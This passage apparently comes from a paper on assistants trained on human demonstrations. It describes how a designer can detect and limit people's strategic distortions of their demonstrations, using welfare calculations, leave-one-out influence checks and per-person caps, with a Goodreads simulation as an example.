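A designer can also look for profitable distortions before anyone uses the system. She can use the rewards estimated from the group that expected no assistant to compute each person's best demonstration given everyone else's, with the quadratic program if the assistant matches features or by trying every option if the game is small. She should record how much the person gains and how much W falls. Someone who gains 3 while a colleague loses 31 matters more than someone who gains 3 while a colleague loses 4. Repeating the calculation for several values of κ shows how much people's own stakes protect the system and identifies the nearly indifferent people whose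 distortions no realistic κ will prevent.

To test whether a few people's demonstrations can dominate the system, the designer can retrain the assistant leaving out one person's data at a time and measure how much its behaviour changes. She can reduce this influence by limiting how many demonstrations count per person and how extreme a feature total can be. These limits also reduce the influence of people whose tastes really are extreme, so she should check who is worse off because of them.

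If these checks reveal insincere data, she should estimate W with and without it before removing any of it. In the Goodreads simulation, removing the false records would have taken the better recommendations away from the niche readers.
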